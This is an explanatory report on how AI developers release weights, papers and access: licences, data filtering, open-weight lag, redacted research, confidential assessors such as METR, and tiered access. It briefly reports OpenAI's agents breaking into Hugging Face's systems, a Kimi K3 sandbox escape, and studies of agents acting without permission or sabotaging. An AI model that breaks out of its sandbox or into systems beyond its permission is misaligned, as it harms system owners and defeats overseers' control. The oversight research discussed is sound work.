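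The senators had less evidence of harm. They mentioned people who used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA that its makers withdrew partly because it gave false answers. They also acknowledged that open models let more people find and fix flaws. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted its licence. Gated downloads continued elsewhere, for example with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules.

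### Licences that forbid certain uses

A use-based licence lets people copy a model but forbids listed uses. Stable Diffusion's licence, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, belongs to a family called Responsible AI Licences. It forbids, among other things, exploiting children, spreading false information to harm others, giving medical advice, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime.

These restrictions also apply to derivatives. If a studio fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on comics and publishes the result, it must include the same restrictions in its licence. A games company that adapts the studio's version and passes it on must do so too. A model also counts as a derivative if its maker trained it on Stable Diffusion's output to imitate Stable Diffusion.

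Such licences spread quickly. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted them by the end of 2023. BLOOM and Llama 2 have use restrictions. But some terms protect a business rather than the public. Llama 2's licence, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission.

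Many strong downloadable models have no such restrictions. Epoch AI, a research group, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) as unrestricted. It lists Google's Gemma 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) as restricted.

Licence restrictions often disappear as people build on a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from models on Hugging Face to the applications built with them. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from model to application, the application's licence dropped restrictions that the model's licence had imposed. This may be mostly carelessness, and it does not show that anyone used the models for a forbidden purpose. But later users may never learn that the restrictions exist.

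Enforcing the clauses is even harder. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) give the example of Meta's models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. To enforce such a clause, a developer has to discover the misuse, identify the user, and sue in a court with jurisdiction, which is seldom possible with a foreign army or an anonymous criminal. Meta's takedown requests over LLaMA concerned unauthorised copying, which is much easier to detect than a forbidden use. The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects weights, since a computer produces them during training. If it does not, a licence may bind only the people who agreed to it, which would exclude those who simply downloaded the weights from a torrent.

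A licence works better against large companies that operate in public. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 under a licence that required some firms with revenue above a threshold to undergo a safety review by Z.ai if they hosted the model for others, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. Z.ai can identify these firms, which have customers to lose and can monitor use by screening requests. The review does not affect people who run the model themselves.

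Advocates of open-source software object to use restrictions in principle. Under the standard definition of open-source software, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a licence may not prevent anyone from using a program in a particular field. Programmers can combine thousands of components partly because they don't have to check whether each author approves of what they are building. If every component had its own list of forbidden uses, they would have to interpret every list. Stable Diffusion's ban on giving medical advice, for instance, might or might not cover a clinic that illustrates a leaflet for patients.

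This objection concerns the burden on legitimate users, so it can be right even if the restrictions prevent some misuse. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI also requires information about training data, in addition to a permissive licence. In a September 2026 report, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the required information, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

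### Leaving hazardous data out of training

A developer can also make the weights themselves less dangerous by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. This protection applies to every copy, including leaked ones.

In 2025, the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its partners published the weights, code and training data of Evo 2, a model that predicts and writes DNA much as a language model predicts and writes words. They trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Evo 2 performed poorly on those viruses, as the team intended. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale, a biotechnology company, removed viruses and certain listed toxins from the training data for the open version of its protein model ESM3.

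The weakness is that someone else can supply the missing data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting the sequences of other such viruses. It could also identify mutations that help SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, escape immunity, although that virus was not in the fine-tuning data. Its score on this task was only 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning thus restored some of the ability, but this is a long way from designing a dangerous virus.

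The effects of filtering may last longer in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models still lacked much of this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, but they could use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who don't already have the information.

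In autumn 2026 Moonshot applied the same idea to hacking. It had found material about security flaws in the texts used midway through Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and in the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed this material and kept general programming skills. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

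This comparison is useful because it isolates the effect of the measures, which was modest. The filtered model still outperformed its predecessor. Ovadya and Whittlestone's conflation problem helps explain why. Hacking is harder to separate from programming than virus genomes are from the rest of biology, because a model that understands code well enough to repair it can probably find many of its flaws.

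If people can add missing data later, it matters who can get that data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes five "biosecurity data levels", based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle microbes. Most biological data would stay open. The stricter levels would cover a small amount of new data that could teach a model what makes a virus more dangerous, such as measurements of how mutations affect its spread. Researchers would have to pass checks to use this data. The proposal resembles the access levels that Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested in 2019, but restricts the data used to build a model instead of the finished model. It cannot restrict virus genomes that are already public, including those that Black and colleagues used.

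### How long withholding delays access

When a developer withholds its weights, the public eventually gets similar ones from someone else. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay on 3 December 2026. He took each open-weight model's score on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched it.

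The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The gap at release has varied a good deal, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

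Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months in September 2026, based on the length of tasks that models could complete.

Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. In July 2026 AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 70 short security tasks, where it matched closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

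Individual tests can give very different impressions of how Chinese and American models compare. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32.2 per cent overall, while top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Yet in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits (working attacks) for flaws in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April, did so in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

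Withholding a leading model's weights delays public access to weights with similar general ability by roughly two to six months, and to weights with similar hacking ability by roughly four to seven. These periods start when the closed model becomes publicly available, so the total delay is longer if its developer first kept it private. They also apply only if every developer with a comparable model withholds its weights. If only American companies stopped releasing weights, the public would still have Kimi K3.1 Pro.

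Hosted access may itself shorten the delay because it allows model stealing, also known as distillation. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of doing this on a large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the US government to consider restricting open releases that depend on unauthorised distillation, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*.

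Like Llama 3.1 405B, Kimi K3 is too large for most people to run themselves. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup needs at least 64 specialised processors. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the best one overall on the index Mozilla used. These hardware requirements delay individuals more than organisations, though two hosting companies offered Kimi K3 on the day its weights appeared, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026).

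AISI treats the four-month gap as time for defenders to prepare. That is longer than the 45 to 90 days security researchers usually allow for fixing a flaw, but fixes do not always reach users in time. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

### The case for openness and the marginal-risk test

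People who favour openness value the independence and research access that downloadable weights provide. They also say that defenders can use the same models as attackers, without sending private data to another company. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. He argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

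Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot (quoted in The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

Openness also limits the power of the largest companies. In August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, had open weights. The economic benefit is harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open-source software adds about 2 per cent to national income in the long run, but acknowledge that few studies cover open-weight AI itself.

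Both sides can agree that a release matters only for what it changes. The marginal-risk test asks how much danger a release adds to what people can already do with closed models, older open ones, or a search engine. It is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's question of whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the test into six steps:

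1. Specify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

The result depends heavily on what the second step compares the model with. Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. That frontier includes closed models, whose developers can monitor and block users. A downloadable model could be weaker than every closed model on that frontier and still give criminals a better unmonitored model than any they had before. The fairer comparison is with what a criminal could obtain and use without being stopped.

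The test can also miss risk that builds up gradually, which Ovadya and Whittlestone called the slow drip problem. Suppose developers may release any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by less than two percentage points. If ten developers each release a model that adds one point, every release would pass, but together they would add ten points. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every release with the level of risk on a fixed starting date, but would then blame the tenth developer for risk that the other nine had created.

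### A middle course for open weights

Some Chinese developers began to release weights more cautiously in 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. It said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. It released the weights on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

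The delay was short for a model of this kind. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and two weeks would give programmers little time to repair them. A longer delay might have been more useful, but it would have put Z.ai at a disadvantage while its competitors released their own models.

Özcan and colleagues propose one tiered standard for all developers. A developer would release a model's weights only after rigorously assessing the risks and giving credible evidence that it could effectively reduce them, and would restrict or withhold more dangerous models. Safety institutes and other experts would set the thresholds and test the models, and governments would enforce the rules and prepare the public for models that are already available. The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers, whereas people often use the marginal-risk test to ask critics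 for evidence of harm.

The United Nations University also treats openness as a matter of degree. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines which AI systems should qualify for a certificate that international organisations give to open technology serving the public. No AI system had yet received it. In a foreword, the Asian Development Bank warns that requiring full openness of weights and training data could increase misuse.

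A tiered standard would still need developers in competing countries to accept the same thresholds. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard in 2025, and pointed out that one company is free to publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

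## Papers and findings released in part, 2024 to 2026

A developer has to decide how to release its written research as well as its model weights. It can publish a paper without the code, delay the paper for some months, or publish a conclusion with part of the evidence blacked out. Unlike model weights, a paper can't be run, so a reader who wants to misuse it has to do some work first. But a paper also has to persuade people, and omissions make its claims harder to check.

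### AlphaFold 3

On 8 May 2024 *Nature* published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, by Abramson, Adler and colleagues at Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes that proteins take when they bind to DNA, RNA or small molecules, which include most drugs. DeepMind had published the code for the previous version, AlphaFold 2, in 2021. The AlphaFold 3 paper came with only pseudocode, a readable outline of the program's steps that a computer can't run.

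Biologists could use the model for non-commercial work through a free website, AlphaFold Server. Each user could make ten predictions a day, so checking 10,000 pairs of proteins would have taken 1,000 days on one account. Users had to pick small molecules from a short list, so they could not test a new drug candidate. The terms also forbade them to train a similar model on the predictions.

Ten scientists protested the publication of AlphaFold3 without its code in an open letter to *Nature*, which hundreds more signed. They wrote that other groups would need months to turn the pseudocode into a working program, and that *Nature*'s rules require authors to share code. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and had asked for the code but not received it. The editors replied in *AlphaFold3 — why did Nature publish it without its code?* (2024) that their policy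 allows exceptions. They added that companies fund most of the world's research and development, and that journals should encourage companies to submit this work for peer review.

DeepMind yielded to pressure sooner than the journal did. Five days after publication, it promised to release the model to academics within six months and doubled the daily limit to 20 predictions. On 11 November 2024, it published the code under a licence that forbids commercial use and began supplying the weights to academics who applied for them.

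By then other groups had rebuilt much of the model from the paper. The Chinese company Baidu described its version, HelixFold3, at the end of August, less than four months after the *Nature* paper. On 9 September Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1, which drug companies could use free through a website. The company reported that Chai-1 placed small molecules correctly in 77 per cent of cases on a standard test, compared with 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3. In November researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which anyone may use commercially. The OpenFold Consortium released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025.

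#### Safety or business

DeepMind gave safety and commercial reasons for the restrictions. It said it had consulted more than 50 specialists in biosecurity and other fields. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its scientific research, told *Nature*'s news staff that the company also had to avoid compromising Isomorphic's drug business.

Commercial motives explain more of what DeepMind did than safety does. A ban on commercial use does little for safety, since someone designing a poison would probably ignore it. The short list of small molecules might have hindered a poisoner, but it also stopped rival drug companies from using the model for the work that Isomorphic sells. Checking who applies for the weights could serve either safety or commercial interests.

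The partial release would have caused little delay as a safety measure, because the paper explained the method well enough for a competent, well-funded team to reproduce it. Withholding the code and weights mainly hindered academics who lacked the computing power and the months needed to do so. It also gave Isomorphic a commercial lead of about four months before its competitors had a free alternative of similar quality.

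### Publication review inside laboratories

The AlphaFold 3 paper was published, so people could debate it. But when a laboratory stops a paper internally, outsiders usually hear of it only if an employee talks to a reporter.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several staff members before they could publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind researchers. Some said the company had become reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. They also said it had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publication might seem hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers about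 security flaws, and said it gives the affected firms time to fix them first.

OpenAI had already restricted its own papers. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives test scores but omits the model's size, training data and hardware, citing both competition and safety. In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two of OpenAI's economic researchers had left partly because the company had become reluctant to publish negative findings about AI's effect on the economy. This adds a third motive, reputation, which readers cannot detect from the published work.

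Counts of published papers are weak evidence of how strict these reviews are. DeepMind says it publishes hundreds of papers a year. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The laboratories do not publish the number of papers they held back, so the share of their research that they release cannot be calculated from these figures.

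### The PHP leak

An embargo ends as soon as anyone who knows the secret reveals it. Security researchers have far more practice with embargoes than AI laboratories do, but in October 2026 they lost control of a serious case.

Researchers who used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, reported two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Under coordinated disclosure, the public should have learned of the flaws when the fixes were ready, but word leaked early. Many people feared that attackers with AI tools would work out the details before website owners could protect themselves. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). PHP's maintainers shipped emergency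 fixes on 21 October.

The feared mass attacks had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) describes successful attacks only on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. The leak still did harm, because readers lost access to large websites.

A leak of this kind can be dangerous even if it contains no technical detail. Someone who knows that a widely used program has a critical flaw knows which program to search, and AI models have made the search much easier. The people keeping the secret therefore have to hide the flaw's existence as well as its details, which is difficult when they also have to warn the programmers who will write the fix and the large sites that will need it first.

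PHP's maintainers were using the delay to prepare a fix, but the Financial Times did not report that anyone was using DeepMind's six-month embargo to prepare a defence. A leak of the embargoed research would mostly have helped Google's competitors.

### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

A laboratory can show evidence it withholds from the public to a confidential reader, an outsider who examines it under an agreement and then publishes a conclusion. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, acted as a confidential reader at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It wanted to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the research.

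Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the information it received, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees. Anthropic refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

On 5 November METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. One of the main supporting numbers is public. Scores on Anthropic's own index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

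METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The deletions included the detailed account of what data METR had used and the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to tell readers whether those conclusions depended on deleted material.

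Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the deletions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the deletions made METR's work harder to check.

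His two reasons are hard to separate, because the same competitors would benefit in both cases. The safety reason is still serious. To show that a technique has made research faster, Anthropic would have to reveal the technique, so the best evidence for the warning would also be useful instructions. But two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to investors, the public was trying to judge exactly what the company had a financial interest in hiding.

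### What a confidential reader can check

The obvious objection to redaction is that readers have to take the conclusion on trust. A confidential reader can answer part of this objection.

METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody with only the public version could have established that. METR's estimate of the acceleration was also higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

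A reader with confidential access can also discount weak evidence that points the other way. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because the employees had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

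An outside reviewer can also judge a report's redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and assessed, among other things, how much Anthropic had removed and whether the stated reasons were good. This check covers only evidence that the company put in the report. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no marked deletions, but it relied heavily on internal tests and surveys that readers saw only in summary. METR states in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

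#### What it cannot repair

METR's report on Anthropic also shows the limits of the arrangement. Much of the hidden evidence could be read in more than one way, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Other specialists cannot examine the data and argue about it, as they would in an ordinary scientific dispute, so they have only METR's judgement. METR itself thinks the public has to rely on it more than is ideal.

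Suppose people think a company's claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and a confidential reader then endorses it. If that reader endorses 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, the chance that the claim is true rises to 75 per cent. An endorsement from a second reader with the same record would raise it to 90 per cent if the two make their mistakes independently. The second endorsement adds much less if both readers work from the same selection of documents and miss the same thing.

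Secrecy also reduces checking inside the assessor's own organisation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes a leak less likely but leaves few colleagues able to look over the work.

Lack of time can limit an outside investigation as much as lack of access. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

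Still, most safety research gets less checking than one confidential reader provides. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked in ten alignment papers for any independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of the main claim, and found none. He coded this small pilot sample alone, so it gives only a rough idea of the field. He calculates that the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28 per cent.

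### Who may redact, delay or veto

A reader with confidential access helps the public only if it can publish unwelcome results. At first, assessors had little power to do this. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, and some later arrangements required METR to submit its evaluation reports to the companies for approval.

In early 2026 METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. None of the companies could veto the public report, but each could withdraw at any point before it approved the release of its own information, and METR would not reveal the withdrawal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that, because METR needed good relations with the companies, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and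 sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders more access in September 2026, but then offered different terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers Anthropic set up. In November, OpenAI made separate agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), these organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the more detailed terms for Apollo and Transluce.

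| Agreement | Does the company have to approve publication? | What can it keep out? | What can the assessor tell readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | No, but a company could withdraw silently | Any non-public information about itself | That redactions matter, if METR considers them highly relevant |
| METR's November report on Anthropic | No | Any non-public information | Whether its conclusions depend on what Anthropic removed |
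| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Yes | Whatever it does not approve | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | No | Redacted passages | That it disagrees with a redaction |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | No | Narrowly defined redactions | That it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the content |
| OpenAI and Apollo | No | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | How redactions affect its conclusions |
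| OpenAI and Transluce | No | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Its other results |

As written, METR's third-tier agreement is the strongest of these. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The November report on acceleration came from an earlier, separate arrangement, so its heavy redactions do not show how Anthropic will use its narrower right to redact under this agreement.

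OpenAI may not remove a finding from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavourable. A rule about conversations with staff could matter more. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines and Apollo cannot establish it independently, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but may not reveal what the engineer said.

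Apollo might struggle to find other proof. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to speak to employees. Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and is not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standard yet exists for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It gives the assessors some of the material its own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved copies of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

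Narrow agreements can still produce good research, but a company that sets the scope can keep a subject out of the report without redacting anything. METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a much broader survey.

Both companies also choose their assessors, so an assessor may soften a report to keep its access. Stanford's proposed staged release board would have addressed this problem. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

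### The disclosure ladder

Navaie's paper, from July 2026, proposes common rules for withholding parts of alignment research. Its disclosure ladder has four levels:

- At L0, researchers publish the code, the evaluation procedure, overall results, a summary of the uncertainties, and any data they can legally share.
- At L1, they publish the same kinds of material but remove details that would increase a model's abilities or help an attacker, such as weights or particular prompts. They also record the reason.
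- At L2, they share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders, who try to replicate the result or break it under an agreement on responsible disclosure.
- At L3, they announce now that the material exists and why they are withholding it, and release it once the risk has fallen or defences exist.

L1, L2 and L3 are not steps on a single scale, despite their numbering. L1 restricts what researchers publish, L2 restricts who sees it, and L3 restricts when. A team could use all three at once, and often should. If a team uses L3 alone, nobody might be able to check the claim for years, but adding L2 lets the team have it checked in the meantime.

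L3 is also a poor fit for software flaws. Announcing that a dangerous finding exists is harmless if the announcement doesn't help anyone reproduce it. News of the PHP flaws alone alarmed the owners of large websites.

Navaie wants researchers to disclose their evidence even when they cannot disclose how to build something. He compares this to drug companies, which publish trial plans and side effects but not how they make the drug. The comparison fits well for tests of whether a model deceives its users, because researchers can report the failures without publishing the weights. It fits METR's report on Anthropic less well, because the evidence for faster progress was largely a description of how Anthropic had achieved it.

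The more useful part of the proposal concerns who decides. A committee would have to approve each restriction, with at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study, and an external specialist. An industrial laboratory could use its own safety team in place of the specialist where the knowledge is proprietary, but it would still need a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. The committee would sign a form with five parts:

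1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible and how serious the harm is;
3. whether redaction, summary or controlled access could reduce it;
4. which level of the ladder applies;
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction.

A public log would record the restriction, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the names of the committee members. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a committee with at least half new members would then review it.

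Navaie's rules would reverse the usual burden of proof by requiring the people who want secrecy to justify it. *Total research transparency would be nice* objects that evaluators such as METR currently have to justify in advance all the information they want to publish, and argues that full openness about research would make AI much easier to govern. Navaie's rules stop well short of full openness. No laboratory has to follow them, and a company could fill the committee with sympathetic experts.

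Navaie's rules offer a way to judge the redactions in METR's report. McCandlish named a threat (faster competitors) and gave a reason to think it serious, and METR's access was a form of L2. He wrote that Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons, but he gave no date or condition for releasing more. Under the rules, the committee could have refused for that omission alone.

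## One model with different permissions for different users, 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving customers different permissions for the same model. Each company set up access tiers, classes of users who get defined capabilities on defined conditions. The upper tiers are a form of trusted access, in which users must prove who they are and what their work is for. The model stays on the company's servers, as in Shevlane's structured access.

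Two customers can therefore send the same request and get different results. For example, the model will write a working attack program for a penetration tester, who attacks a client's systems with permission to find their weak points. If a stranger asks for the same program, an older, weaker model answers instead, or the request fails.

### From 50 organisations to the general public

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not release the model to the public, but gave access through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had an equally capable model.

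Reports differ on how many organisations took part. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations, a little over 50 in total. Crypto Valley Journal's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded Mythos-class model* (2026) gives "more than 40", which seems to leave out the named partners.

On 2 June Anthropic offered about 150 more organisations access to its Mythos model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total with access at about 200. But according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new organisation first had to meet its security requirements. About 200 organisations had therefore been offered access by that date, and between 50 and 200 were using the model.

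A week later, Anthropic released the next version under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which does not answer risky requests in certain fields. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

Anthropic then widened access in several steps. In August it let business customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, run scans on Mythos 5, though they could not prompt the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches cannot steer the model towards an attack. The list would still help an attacker who scanned somebody else's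 code, so the arrangement also depends on customers scanning only their own.

With version 5.1, Anthropic let Fable's users search source code for flaws but not build exploits for them. In October it opened Mythos to security teams that passed a new set of checks. By November, when it released version 5.2, vetted organisations could apply for access to Mythos through two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

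### How a request falls back to a weaker model

Fable 5's safeguards are classifiers that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to distil its answers into a rival model. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a far better experience than a refusal. That is fair, because Opus 4.8 was its strongest public model until Fable 5's release, so someone whose innocent question about vaccines is flagged still gets a good answer.

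When the API blocks a request to Fable, it returns a reason, according to Anthropic's system card, the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards. Another model answers the request only if the programmer has set this up.

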